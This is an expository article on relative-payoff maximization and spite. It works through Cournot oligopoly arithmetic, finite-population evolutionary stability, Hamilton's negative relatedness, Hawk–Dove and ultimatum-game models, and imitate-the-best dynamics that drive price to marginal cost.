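# Relative-payoff maximization and spiteful equilibria in oligopoly and evolutionary game theory

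## What is a relative payoff, and why can it pay to harm yourself?

A player's relative payoff is its own payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals. A firm that earns 50 while its competitors earn 20 on average has a relative payoff of 30, and so does a firm that loses 10 while its competitors lose 40 on average. A player that maximizes its relative payoff tries to get as far ahead of its rivals as it can, rather than to earn as much as it can. Economists study this behaviour mainly in oligopolies, which are markets with only a few sellers. It is also a topic in evolutionary game theory, which studies which behaviours spread when the more successful ones survive or are imitated.

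Someone who cares about relative payoff will sometimes accept a loss if it lowers rivals' payoffs more. Such an action is called spiteful, a usage that Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, trace to the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In a spiteful equilibrium, everyone acts spitefully to some degree, and nobody can improve their relative payoff by being less spiteful.

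Economists took an interest in spite because it threatens a standard defence of the assumption that firms maximize profit. Milton Friedman had conjectured that firms survive by maximizing profit, so theorists may treat surviving firms as profit maximizers. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this is not generally true of firms with market power, which are large enough to move the price. Such a firm can give up some profit to hurt its competitors more than itself, and so become more likely to survive than they are. The arithmetic can be shown with just a market, though the full argument also requires an account of how selection works.

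### Three firms and one price

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French mathematician Augustin Cournot imagined two proprietors who each own a spring and compete to sell the water. Economists now call a market a Cournot market if firms choose how much of the same good to produce and their total output determines the price.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008) designed the following example for a laboratory experiment in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. Three firms produce at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output, with a floor at zero. If the firms together produce 90 units, each unit sells for 30. A firm's profit is the price times its own quantity.

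Suppose first that the three firms choose their outputs together to maximize their joint profit. With total output Q, that profit is (120 − Q) × Q, which is zero at Q = 0 and Q = 120 and peaks halfway, at Q = 60. Each firm then produces 20, the price is 60 and each earns 1,200. This is the collusive outcome. It is fragile because, if the other two firms stay at 20, a firm can raise its profit to 1,600 by doubling its output to 40. The price then falls to 40, and the other two earn 800 each.

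Now suppose each firm maximizes its own profit. A firm that produces q while its two rivals together produce R earns (120 − R − q) × q, which is largest when q is half of 120 − R. When all three firms produce the same amount, R equals 2q, so q must be 30. The price is then 30 and each firm earns 900. This is the market's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice.

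The third benchmark is the Walrasian outcome, named after the economist Léon Walras. Price equals marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), as if no firm could influence the price. Marginal cost is zero here, so the price must also be zero, which requires a total output of 120. Each firm produces 40 and earns nothing.

### Paying one to take thirty

At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 30 units. If one firm produces 31 instead, total output rises to 91 and the price falls to 29. That firm's profit falls from 900 to 31 × 29 = 899. Each rival still sells 30 units, but at the lower price its profit falls from 900 to 870. Because the firm loses only 1 while each rival loses 30, its relative payoff rises from 0 to 29.

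The extra unit hurts the firm that produces it much less than it hurts its rivals. It lowers the price for everybody, but only that firm has an extra unit to sell, and the revenue from it almost exactly makes up for the lower price on the firm's other units. The two effects must nearly cancel at a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise the firm could increase its profit by producing more or less. The rivals receive the lower price without any extra revenue to offset it.

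Each further unit costs the firm more. If the rivals stay at 30, the second extra unit costs the firm 3, the third 5 and the fifteenth 29, while each rival loses 30 every time. The sixteenth would cost the firm 31, more than each rival would lose, so a firm that cared only about its margin over the others would stop at an output of 45. There it earns 675, a quarter less than it earned at 30, and each rival earns 450.

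Rivals with the same aim will not stay at 30. Because all firms sell at the same price and have no costs, a firm's relative payoff is the price times the difference between its own quantity and its rivals' average quantity. As long as the price is above zero, the bigger seller is ahead, so every firm wants to be the bigger seller. If its two rivals each produce r, a firm gets its largest lead by producing 60 − r/2, which is 45 when the rivals produce 30. All three firms can follow this rule and produce the same amount only if each produces 40. The price is then zero, so selling more than the others gives a firm no lead.

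A firm that cares only about how its profit compares with its rivals' will keep producing 40 units, even though it earns nothing. If it cut its output to 20, the price would rise to 20 and it would earn 400, so a profit maximizer would make the cut. But its two rivals, still selling 40 units each, would then earn 800 each, leaving the firm 400 behind.

### One weight, from collusion to cost

Few real firms are likely to care about the comparison alone. A more flexible objective is

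own profit − λ × rivals' average profit,

where λ (lambda) is the weight on rivals' profit. At λ = 0 the firm is an ordinary profit maximizer and at λ = 1 it maximizes relative payoff. A negative weight means that the firm counts its rivals' profit as a good thing.

The equilibrium is easy to find for any straight-line demand. Let the price be a − bQ, let each unit cost c to produce, and let there be n firms. When a firm produces one more unit, three things happen to its objective. It gains the margin on that unit, a − bQ − c. It loses b on each of the q units it was already selling, because the price has dropped by b. And its rivals' average profit falls by b times their average quantity, which I­­ts objective counts as a gain with weight λ. At the best output the three add up to zero:

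(a − bQ − c) − bq + λb × (rivals' average quantity) = 0.

If all firms choose the same quantity, then Q = nq and the rivals' average is q as well, which leaves

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1 − λ)).

In the three-firm market, a = 120, b = 1 and c = 0, so each firm produces 120 / (4 − λ). The last column below gives the buyers' surplus, which is the total buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

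| Weight λ | What each firm maximizes | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | joint profit of all three firms | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 0 | own profit | 30 | 30 | 900 | 4,050 |
| 0.5 | own profit minus half the rivals' average | 34.3 | 17.1 | 588 | 5,290 |
| 1 | own profit minus the rivals' average | 40 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 |

At λ = −2, each firm maximizes its own profit plus twice the average profit of its two rivals. This sum equals the total profit of all three firms, so the result is collusion.

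At λ = 1 the second and third effects cancel. The firm loses revenue on its own units when the price falls, but it gains the same amount in the comparison because its rivals lose revenue on theirs. Only the margin on the extra unit is left, so the firm expands until that margin is gone. It behaves like a seller too small to influence the price, which is what Alós-Ferrer and Ania mean by "feeling small". The effects cancel only if the goods are identical. If the goods differ, a firm's extra output lowers its own price more than its rivals' prices, and some margin remains.

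At λ = 1, the price falls to cost with any number of firms from two up. For smaller weights, the formula implies that n firms with weight λ charge the same price as n / (1 − λ) ordinary profit maximizers. For example, three firms with λ = 1/2 charge the same price as six ordinary firms, and three with λ = −2 charge the monopoly price.

This is why some economists use the weight to measure how tough competition is. *Competition and Privatization Policy* (Matsumura and Okamura, 2009) varies the weight on rivals' profit to move smoothly from monopoly through Cournot to the Walrasian outcome without changing the number of firms. Its weight multiplies the sum of the rivals' profits, so with three firms a weight of 1/2 corresponds to a λ of 1. A later paper, *Competition and privatization policies revisited*, uses the average instead, so a weight of 1 means the same thing however many firms there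 are.

Matsumura and Okamura give several reasons to think that real weights are above zero. Companies often judge managers against their peers, experimenters find spiteful behaviour in the laboratory, relative performance matters for evolutionary stability, and owners who could choose the weight strategically would choose a positive one. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, which the formula does not provide.

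Under this formula, relative payoffs always sum to zero across the players, so the firms gain nothing from mutual spite. Three firms that earn 1,200 each have a relative payoff of zero, and so do three firms that earn nothing. When all three move from λ = 0 to λ = 1, each gives up 900 and its relative payoff stays at zero.

Buyers gain more from this than the firms lose. Moving from the Nash equilibrium to the Walrasian outcome lowers the three firms' combined profit by 2,700 and gives buyers 3,150. Even when one firm raises its output from 30 to 31, the firms lose 61 in total and buyers gain 90.5. Lower profits might drive some firms out, which could in principle undo the benefit. Satoh and Tanaka's *Free entry oligopoly, Cournot, Bertrand and relative profit maximization* examines this in a market with differentiated goods and free entry. Fewer firms operate when they all maximize relative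 profit, but the price is still lower than under ordinary profit maximization, whether the firms set quantities or prices. The "spite" in a market like this one is therefore among the sellers, and contests without buyers can turn out quite differently.

### Rank and market share

Relative payoff is different from coming first or having the largest share of sales, which are what people often mean by beating the competition. All three can still push a firm in the same direction.

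A firm's rank does not depend on the size of its lead. With two rivals at 30, a firm comes first with any output above 30 and below 60. If a prize went to the most profitable firm, producing 31 would win it and lower the firm's profit by only 1, so the firm would have no reason to go on to 45. A firm can also beat its rivals' average without being first. If it earns 10 and its rivals earn 12 and 2, its relative payoff is +3 and it ranks second. Differences in fixed costs also separate rank from relative payoff. In one version of their experiment, Apesteguia and colleagues gave one firm a bonus of 50 whatever it produced. That firm ranks first when all firms produce the same output, but the bonus does not change the output that maximizes its relative payoff, because it adds the same constant to the difference at every output.

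The incentive to rank first is still much the same in the symmetric three-firm market. If all three firms produce the same amount below 40, any one of them can earn the highest profit by producing slightly more.

Market share is a cruder target than relative payoff. A firm's share of sales rises with every unit it adds, whatever happens to the price. If its two rivals each produced 30, a firm that produced 60 would hold half the market, but the price would be zero and no firm would earn anything. Its relative payoff would also be zero, the same as if it had stayed at 30. The contrast is sharper in a market with production costs, because the largest seller makes the largest loss once the price is below marginal cost. A relative maximizer would then cut output, while a firm that pursued only market share would keep expanding.

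### Spiteful behaviour and spiteful preferences

Nothing so far requires ill will. The firm that produces 31 may want its rivals to lose money only because something it values, such as survival or a manager's bonus, depends on how its profit compares with theirs. By contrast, an agent with a spiteful preference values another's loss for its own sake, whether or not it brings any advantage. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, reserve the word "spite" for this intrinsic motive and exclude harm inflicted for instrumental reasons. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, make a similar distinction for what they call psychological spite, in which harm is the end in itself and any benefit is secondary.

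Quantities and profits in a market don't show whether a firm harms its rivals to gain an advantage or because it wants to harm them, since a firm with λ = 1 produces the same amount either way. A better test is to remove the advantage and see whether the harm continues. Watson and colleagues ran a similar test with 346 online participants, who each made a single anonymous decision. They could give up as many as 10 points, and for each one a partner (in fact a computer program) would gain or lose three. Anyone maximizing relative payoff should have given up all 10 points to destroy 30. On the whole, participants tended to be generous, though less so after reading that others had been spiteful. Because they had nothing to win by finishing ahead of the partner, the result is evidence against a widespread taste for harm but little evidence about how the same people would behave as competitors.

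Biologists use an even stricter definition of spite, under which most of the firms described here would not be spiteful. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, count an act as spiteful only if it lowers the actor's lifetime fitness after all its consequences are included. Their example is an animal that holds a larger territory than it needs. The animal has fewer offspring at first, but those offspring face less competition, and when that benefit outweighs the initial loss, Patel and colleagues classify the behaviour as selfish. Economists can still call the firm that moves from 30 to 31 spiteful because they measure the cost in profit, and the firm does earn less. Whether it also loses in the long run depends on what determines which firms survive.

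## Why does selection in a small population favour spite?

Milton Friedman's 1953 defence of profit maximization does not require managers to calculate anything. A firm may choose its output by habit, by rule of thumb or at random. If the choice happens to be close to what a well-informed profit maximizer would have made, the firm prospers and has money to grow. Otherwise it loses resources and survives only as long as outsiders fund it.

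This is plausible for wheat farmers, none of whom can affect the price of wheat, but it fails with two sellers. Suppose again that production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus total output. If both firms maximize profit, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If one switches to 50, the price falls to 30, and that firm earns 1,500 while its competitor earns 1,200. By Friedman's standard the switch was a mistake, because it cost the firm 100. But as Schaffer pointed out in 1989, if higher profit means better odds of surviving a bad year, the firm that switched is now more likely to survive than its competitor.

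Friedman's argument has other weak points. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* examines the argument in a model of a whole economy, where prices change as profitable firms grow, so the conditions that made a firm successful may not last. Schaffer's objection requires only a single market with few firms.

### When is a strategy stable?

John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable (an ESS) if, once a whole population uses it, a small group of mutants doing something else cannot invade. His criteria assume an infinite population whose members meet in random pairs, so that mutants and ordinary players face the same mix of opponents. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept to finite populations and to contests among more than two players.

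In a finite population, a lone mutant never meets itself, so it faces only ordinary players, while ordinary players sometimes face the mutant. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, attributes the difference between finite and infinite populations to this small asymmetry.

Take first the case where everybody competes with everybody else at once, as firms in a single market do. Write Π(x | y, …) for the payoff of a player who uses x when its opponents use y and so on. A strategy s is a finite-population ESS if, for every alternative s′,

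Π(s′ | s, s, …, s) ≤ Π(s | s′, s, …, s).

On the left is the payoff of a single deviator. On the right is the payoff of a player who has kept to s and now has the deviator as one of its opponents. The condition for a Nash equilibrium has the same left side but a different right side:

Π(s′ | s, s, …, s) ≤ Π(s | s, s, …, s).

We test for a Nash equilibrium by comparing the deviator's payoff with what it would have earned by not deviating. In Schaffer's test for a finite-population ESS, we compare it with what the others earn after the deviation. The two tests give opposite results in the duopoly. If both firms sell 40 units and one switches to 50, its profit falls from 1,600 to 1,500, so 40 passes the Nash test. But its competitor earns only 1,200, so 40 fails Schaffer's test. If both firms sell 60 units, the price is zero. A firm that cuts back to 30 raises its profit from zero to 900, so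 60 is not a Nash equilibrium. Its competitor, still selling 60 units, earns more, 1,800, so 60 passes Schaffer's test.

The link with relative payoffs takes two lines. Define the deviator's lead as

D(s′) = Π(s′ | s, s, …, s) − Π(s | s′, s, …, s).

If s′ is s, the lead is zero. The ESS condition requires that D(s′) is never above zero, so no strategy gives a larger lead than s when everyone else plays s. Equivalently, s is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's payoff is its relative payoff. Selection by comparative success therefore favours the same strategies that players who cared only about their lead would choose, even if nobody in the population wants a lead.

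### Why the stable price equals marginal cost

In a Cournot market, the finite-population ESS is the Walrasian outcome, and the proof does not need straight-line demand. Let C(q) be the cost of producing q, let q\* be each firm's output in the Walrasian outcome and let p\* be the price there. By definition, q\* is the most profitable output for a firm that takes p\* as given, so for any other output q,

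C(q) − C(q\*) ≥ p\*(q − q\*).

Now let one firm produce q while the rest stay at q\*, and call the new price p. Both kinds of firm sell at this price, so the deviator's lead is

p(q − q\*) − [C(q) − C(q\*)] ≤ (p − p\*)(q − q\*).

If the deviator produces more than q\*, the price falls below p\* and the right side is negative. If it produces less, the price rises above p\* and the right side is again negative. Either way, the deviator earns less than its rivals. At any other shared output, a firm can earn more than its rivals by producing slightly more if price is above marginal cost, or slightly less if price is below it.

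Schaffer showed this for two firms. In 1997, Fernando Vega-Redondo extended it to any number and showed that firms that imitate one another reach the same outcome. Alós-Ferrer and Ania add that the Walrasian output resists more than one deviator at a time. If several firms switch to the same larger output, the price falls further, and because they sell more at that price, they do worse than the firms that stayed at q\*. This result is stronger than Schaffer's definition requires, since two simultaneous mutants could still displace a strategy that satisfies it.

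### Who does the deviator have to beat?

In the examples so far, the deviator harmed every firm it was compared with. But an economy may contain many similar markets, and a firm that drives down the price in one does not harm firms in the others. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether the comparison includes these unharmed firms.

Suppose there are N firms in all, which compete in random groups of n, and suppose a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average of the other N − 1 firms. The deviator always faces n − 1 ordinary firms. An ordinary firm has n − 1 opponents out of N − 1 possible ones, so the chance that the deviator is among them is (n − 1)/(N − 1). The harm therefore enters the comparison with only that weight. The stable strategy is therefore the one that firms would choose if their weight on rivals' profit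 were

λ = (n − 1)/(N − 1).

Ireland derives the same weight for N firms divided into fixed markets of n firms each, because n − 1 of the deviator's N − 1 competitors for survival are in its own market. The biological argument therefore gives a value for the weight on rivals' profit, which until now was a free parameter.

In the duopoly, n = 2 and λ = 1/(N − 1). By the output formula for linear demand, each firm then produces 120/(3 − λ).

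| Firms in the population (N) | Weight λ | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 48 | 24 | 1,152 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 1,428 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 41.4 | 37.2 | 1,541 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 40.1 | 39.7 | 1,595 |
| no limit | 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |

Most of the effect is gone by the time the population reaches a dozen. Suppose every firm produces 40 units and one raises its output to 41. The price falls to 39, the deviator's profit falls by 1 and its rival's falls by 40. In a population of five, the rival's loss lowers the average profit of the other four firms by 10, so the deviator comes out ahead. In a population of 101, it lowers the average of the other hundred by only 0.4, so the deviator comes out behind. The two losses are equal at N = 41. A smaller increase would still put the deviator ahead in the larger population, because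 a very small increase barely reduces its own profit, so the stable output stays above 40 at every finite population size.

With an infinite population, the weight is zero and the stable strategy is a Nash strategy, as in Maynard Smith's version. This limit is usually a safe approximation, but Neill gives cases where it fails. Suppose ordinary players earn 2 against each other and 0 against a mutant, while a mutant earns 2 against an ordinary player and −1 against another mutant. A mutant then harms ordinary players without lowering its own payoff. The ordinary strategy is stable by Maynard Smith's criteria, but in any finite population a single mutant earns exactly 2, while the ordinary players average slightly less because they sometimes meet it. The mutants keep their advantage until there are three of them, so the harmful strategy can persist in a population of any size.

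Adding separate markets moves the stable outcome towards the Nash equilibrium. A population can also grow by adding firms to a single market, and then the Nash price falls towards the stable price instead. If all N firms share a market, n = N and λ stays at 1, so the stable outcome is Walrasian whatever the number of firms. With price equal to 120 minus total output, the Nash price is 40 with two firms, 30 with three, about 11 with ten and about 1.2 with a hundred. It falls because each firm in a crowded market sells so little that it has hardly any revenue to protect by holding output back. Spite is as strong as ever in such a market but has little effect on the price, since ordinary profit maximizers would already have driven it close to cost.

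Ireland puts both effects into one formula for the markup:

(price − marginal cost) / price = (N − n) / (ε n (N − 1)),

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If N is fixed and the firms are regrouped into fewer, larger markets, n rises and the price falls for two reasons: each firm has less market power, and a deviator now harms more of the firms it has to beat.

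Ireland also raises a difficulty with treating all N firms alike. Suppose there are two markets with two firms each. A deviator in the first market earns −1 and its rival earns −10, while both firms in the second market earn 2. The deviator has earned more than the average of the other three firms, which is −2, so by the definition its strategy can invade. But a firm earning 2 has little reason to copy one that is losing money. Ireland therefore considers a stricter condition, under which only deviators that at least break even can spread.

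Ireland's condition matters when firms have fixed costs. If each firm in the duopoly has a fixed cost of 1,500 and N is five, each would lose about 72 at the stable output of 43.6, although each would earn 100 at the Nash output. Under the condition, selection raises output only to about 42.2, where profit is zero, so it does not bankrupt the firms. A firm that expanded further would lose money and other firms would not copy it, while a firm that cut back would earn less than its rivals.

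### Hamilton's negative relatedness

Biologists reached much the same formula by another route. In 1970 W. D. Hamilton asked whether evolution could ever produce an animal that harms itself in order to harm another more. His general rule for social behaviour is that a trait spreads if

−C + RB > 0.

Here C is the fitness the actor loses and B is the effect on the recipient's fitness. R, their relatedness, measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to share the actor's genes. Parents who sacrifice themselves for offspring can satisfy the rule because R and B are both positive. When an animal harms another, B is negative, so if the act also reduces the actor's own fitness, the rule can hold only if R is negative too.

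In a small population R is negative even between strangers. By definition, an actor's average relatedness to the whole population, itself included, is zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1. If it has the same relatedness R to each of the other N − 1 members, then

1 + (N − 1)R = 0, so R = −1/(N − 1).

An animal that gives up C to do total harm H therefore gains by Hamilton's rule if C is less than H/(N − 1). The same condition applies to the firm that moved from 40 to 41 units, which gave up 1 to do harm of 40 and got ahead in populations smaller than 41. With more than one rival in the market, the harm falls on n − 1 firms, each with relatedness −1/(N − 1). These values sum to −(n − 1)/(N − 1), which is −λ.

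Patel and colleagues accept that such behaviour spreads but deny that it is spite, because they count its benefits differently. When an animal harms some competitors, the rest face less competition, and the actor or its offspring are among those who benefit. The figure of −1/(N − 1) comes from measuring relatedness against a population that includes the actor, so the relatedness term includes the actor's own share of that benefit. Patel and colleagues instead count this share as a direct benefit to the actor, and measure relatedness by comparing the actor's similarity to the victims with its similarity to the unharmed bystanders. If an animal harms others at random, it is on average equally similar to both groups, so relatedness (R) is zero and the behaviour can spread only if it benefits the actor directly. They conclude that true spite requires an animal to tell kin from non-kin and harm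 the non-kin.

Both accounting methods predict the same behaviour. In Patel and colleagues' model of animals that compete for territory, the stable territory size is 1/(aN), where N is the population size and a measures how steeply the loss of offspring rises with territory size. Halving the population therefore doubles the territory. An earlier model gave the same result, described there as spite. Patel and colleagues also explain that in a small population, an individual that harms a competitor gets back a large share of the room this creates.

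### Local competition in a large population

That explanation suggests that spite depends on how many individuals compete with one another, rather than on the size of the whole species. If young birds compete for nest sites only within one wood, a bird that harms its neighbour may well free a site for its own offspring, whereas if the young scatter across a continent before competing, the site goes to a stranger's offspring. In *Spite and the scale of competition*, Gardner and West (2004) argue that local competition favours spite, and that many earlier models in which spite evolved had implicitly assumed local competition. They find that once the scale of competition is made explicit, the conditions for spite are less restrictive than biologists had supposed.

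Christian Hilbe's local replicator dynamics, a model of 2011 that Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, restates, shows how complete the substitution can be. The population is infinite, but individuals interact and reproduce within random groups of size N. If G is the table of payoffs and Gᵀ is the same table with the players' roles swapped, selection acts as though the payoffs were

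G − (G + Gᵀ)/N.

Apart from a constant factor, this is G − Gᵀ/(N − 1), a player's own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) times its opponent's. An infinite population that competes in groups of five produces the same degree of spite as a population of five.

Animals that stay close to home compete locally, which favours spite, but they are also surrounded by relatives, which works against it. In Patel and colleagues' territory model the two effects cancel exactly, so the stable territory does not depend on how far offspring disperse. Harm that spares relatives avoids this problem. Many bacteria release toxins they are immune to, so the damage falls on other strains. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, tested the theory with one such species, a common cause of infections. Spiteful strains did better when competition was local than when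 it was global, and better at intermediate than at high relatedness among neighbours. The second result makes sense because a bacterium surrounded by its own clones has few victims within reach.

### Hawks, doves and one-on-one selection

John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz take local comparison to its limit. In Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, the population is infinite, individuals meet in random pairs, and each compares its payoff only with that of the opponent it has just met. The one that did worse may switch to the other's type, with a probability proportional to the difference. If a(i, j) is what type i earns against type j, the share x(i) of type i changes at the rate

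x(i) × Σ x(j) [a(i, j) − a(j, i)],

with the sum taken over all types j. In the standard model, the comparison is with the average payoff of the whole population, and no spite evolves. Morgan and Steiglitz also mix the two kinds of comparison, with a parameter α that runs from 0 for the standard model to 1 for purely one-on-one selection. The mixture is equivalent to the standard model with every payoff replaced by own payoff minus α times the opponent's. For two players, α is therefore the same thing as λ.

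Their example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals dispute a resource worth V. Doves share it. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers a cost C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. If C is greater than V, the standard model settles at a fraction V/C of Hawks. With one-on-one selection mixed in, the fraction is

(V/C) × (1 + α)/(1 − α),

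and once α reaches (C − V)/(C + V), there are no Doves left. Morgan and Steiglitz simulated a population of 1,000 with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, which puts the threshold at 0.2. The number of Hawks settled at 667 for α = 0, at 815 for α = 0.1 and at 1,000 for α = 0.2 and above. Everyone was worse off as a result. The average payoff per contest is about 0.07 in the mixed population and −0.1 when all are Hawks.

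Substituting 1/(N − 1) for α in the same expression gives the finite-population ESS, which is to play Hawk with probability (V/C) × N/(N − 2), as long as this is below 1. If V/C is two thirds, the probability is 0.68 in a population of 100, 0.83 in a population of ten, and 1 in a population of six or fewer. Schaffer found in 1988 that animals in finite populations should play Hawk more often, and that this tendency grows as the population shrinks.

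An ESS calculation leaves out chance, which also matters in small populations. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, account for chance by computing the probability that the descendants of a single mutant eventually take over. With V = 3 and C = 10, a large population would contain 30 per cent Hawks. Even with C this high, a Hawk mutant among Doves is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be in populations of up to about 13. Chalub and Souza call Hawk an insuperable strategy, one that guarantees that no opponent gets a higher payoff than the player using it. They prove that every symmetric two-player game has such a strategy. An insuperable strategy need not be a Nash strategy, and Hawk remains insuperable in Hawk–Dove however large C is.

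Their public-goods example shows the same conflict without any fighting. Each of N players may put one coin into a pot, the pot is multiplied by r, and all N share the result equally. If r is greater than N, a player who contributes a coin gets back more than one, so even a selfish player should contribute. But a player who keeps the coin gets the same share of the pot as everyone else and ends up one coin ahead of each contributor. With r = 5 and three players, withholding costs a player two thirds of a coin and each of the others five thirds, yet selection by comparative payoff favours it.

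When the benefits of prosocial behaviour rise, selection can start to favour spite over it. Patrick Forber and Rory Smead published this finding in 2014, and Heydon (2023) analyses it in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*. Suppose a prosocial player gives its partner a benefit b, and a spiteful player loses c by withholding it. A lone spiteful player in a population of N earns b − c, because everyone it meets is prosocial. The others miss out on b whenever they meet the spiteful player, so they average b − b/(N − 1). The spiteful player therefore earns more than the others if c is less than b/(N − 1). With eleven players and c = 1, that is false for b = 5 and true for b = 20, because raising b increases the others' loss while c stays the same.

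In Smead and Forber's models of populations whose size can change, untargeted spite can evolve in any finite population. Spite can also help maintain the conditions that favour it, because it limits population growth and small populations favour spite.

### Spite in bargaining

Spite arises in two recent models for reasons that have little to do with small population size. Both use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, both get nothing. A player counts as spiteful if it offers little when proposing and demands a lot when responding, since this prevents most deals at its own expense.

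Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, divide players into prejudiced and unprejudiced. Offers and demands are either half or a tenth of the sum being divided. Prejudiced players adjust theirs by e, in favour of other prejudiced players and against unprejudiced ones. Spite is uncommon when e is below 0.2. It jumps at 0.2, and with strong selection in a population of 100, about half of all players are spiteful. The jump is larger in larger populations, which is the opposite of Schaffer's effect.

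The threshold follows from the rules of the game. When two prejudiced spiteful players meet, each raises its offer from 0.1 to 0.1 + e and lowers its demand from 0.5 to 0.5 − e. The offer meets the demand only if e is at least 0.2. Spiteful players can then make deals with each other while still refusing poor offers from outsiders. The trait that spreads is therefore discrimination, and "spite" describes only how these players treat the other group. This fits the finding that hostility to outsiders produced no sharp rise in spite unless players also favoured their own kind. It is also close to Patel and colleagues' claim that spite requires discrimination, although here the players recognize prejudice instead of kinship.

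*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models an owner and a worker who bargain repeatedly over a renewable resource, such as a fishery. They harvest and deplete the resource when they agree, and it can recover when they don't. If it grows back quickly, fair splits dominate and spite stays low. If it grows back slowly, a cycle can appear in which low offers and high demands block deals while the resource is depleted, the resource recovers, the players split it fairly, and the harvest depletes it again. The pattern depends on repeated dealings and on populations large enough for selection to outweigh chance. Refusing a deal lowers both players' payoffs now but brings them a richer resource later, so much of this spite seems closer to patience over the whole relationship.

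### How often do the conditions hold?

Many biologists have regarded spite as a curiosity. The usual reason, given in The Scientist's *Spite's roots*, is that relatedness low enough to favour it should occur only in small populations, or in insect colonies whose sterile workers have no reproduction of their own to lose. Early mathematical work on territorial birds also found that only a little untargeted spite could evolve, and only in small populations. Chalub and Souza acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that animals become more aggressive as populations shrink. They point out that small populations also tend to consist of close relatives, which works against aggression and could hide the effect.

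Gardner and West answer that the group of individuals that compete with one another must be small, which is possible even in a species with an enormous population. The bacterial experiment supports them, though under conditions the experimenters chose. Morgan and Steiglitz reply similarly and suggest looking for spite wherever one-on-one outcomes decide who survives. However, they expect such outcomes to determine only part of an animal's success, which would make α small in nature. When α is small, the share of Hawks rises by a factor of only about 1 + 2α.

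Oligopolies have few sellers by definition, so they meet the condition on numbers, but each seller may be compared with firms outside its own market. A bank that lends to thousands of firms in hundreds of markets may judge each against all the others, which makes the weight on rivals' profit close to zero. If a firm instead looks only at its direct competitors and copies the one that earned the most, N equals n and the weight is 1.

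## How does copying the most profitable firm drive price down to cost?

A manager who knows little about demand can still see which competitor made the most money last quarter and copy it. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models a Cournot market in which every firm does this and almost nothing else, and shows that the price ends up at marginal cost. The same firms stay in business throughout, and only their outputs change.

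### The procedure

The firms have identical costs and choose their outputs from a list of evenly spaced quantities. For the three-firm market, let the list run from 20 to 40 in steps of half a unit. Each period then goes as follows:

1. Every firm produces its chosen quantity, and total output sets the price.
2. Every firm sees what each of the others produced and earned.
3. For the next period, each firm adopts the quantity that earned the most. If there is a tie, it picks one of the winners at random.
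4. With a small probability ε, a firm ignores step 3 and picks any quantity on the list at random.

Economists call step 3 "imitate-the-best". Step 4 represents experiments, errors and new managers with their own ideas, and we will call all of these "mistakes". The firms do not need to know the demand curve, or even that their output affects the price.

Without the mistakes in step 4, the market would soon stop changing. Firms copy whichever firm earned the most, and once they all produce the same amount, there is nothing else to copy. Any shared output, whether 20, 30 or 40, could then last forever.

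Suppose all three firms produce 30 and earn 900 each, and one of them produces 40 by mistake. The price falls to 20. The firm that made the mistake earns 800 and the other two earn 600 each, so they copy it. Now suppose all three produce 40 and earn nothing, and one produces 30 by mistake. The price rises to 10. That firm now earns 300, but the other two earn 400 each, so nobody copies it and it goes back to 40.

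The same thing happens from any other shared output: the others copy an increase, because the bigger seller is ahead, and ignore a cut.

### Stochastic stability

Because firms never stop making mistakes, the market never settles permanently in one state. Theorists therefore study the share of time it spends in each state over the long run, and how these shares change as the probability of a mistake, ε, approaches zero. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not also approach zero.

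Suppose the three firms can produce only 30 or 40, and each has a 1 per cent chance in any period of producing the wrong quantity. If all three are at 30, a single mistake is enough to move them to 40. The chance that at least one firm makes it is about 3 per cent per period, so the move takes 34 periods on average. Moving back to 30 requires all three firms to make the mistake in the same period, because if only two did, they would earn 600 each while the third earned 800. The chance of three simultaneous mistakes is one in a million, so the market is at 30 in only about one period in 30,000. If the chance of a mistake is 0.1 per cent, that becomes one period in 3 million. Only the state in which all firms produce 40 is stochastically stable.

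With a longer list of quantities, theorists count how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to move between states. A single mistake can move the market from any other shared output to the Walrasian outcome, but leaving that outcome takes at least two. When ε is tiny, two simultaneous mistakes are far rarer than one, so the market spends nearly all its time at the Walrasian outcome. Alós-Ferrer and Ania extend the result to other games in which some strategy earns more than those who deviate from it, however many deviate at once.

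A "very long run" could mean centuries, so the speed of convergence matters. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) simulates nine firms, shuffled each period into three markets of three. The firms chose among five quantities between 20 and 40, and one choice in five was random. When firms copied the best performer in their own market, output reached the Walrasian level in about ten periods.

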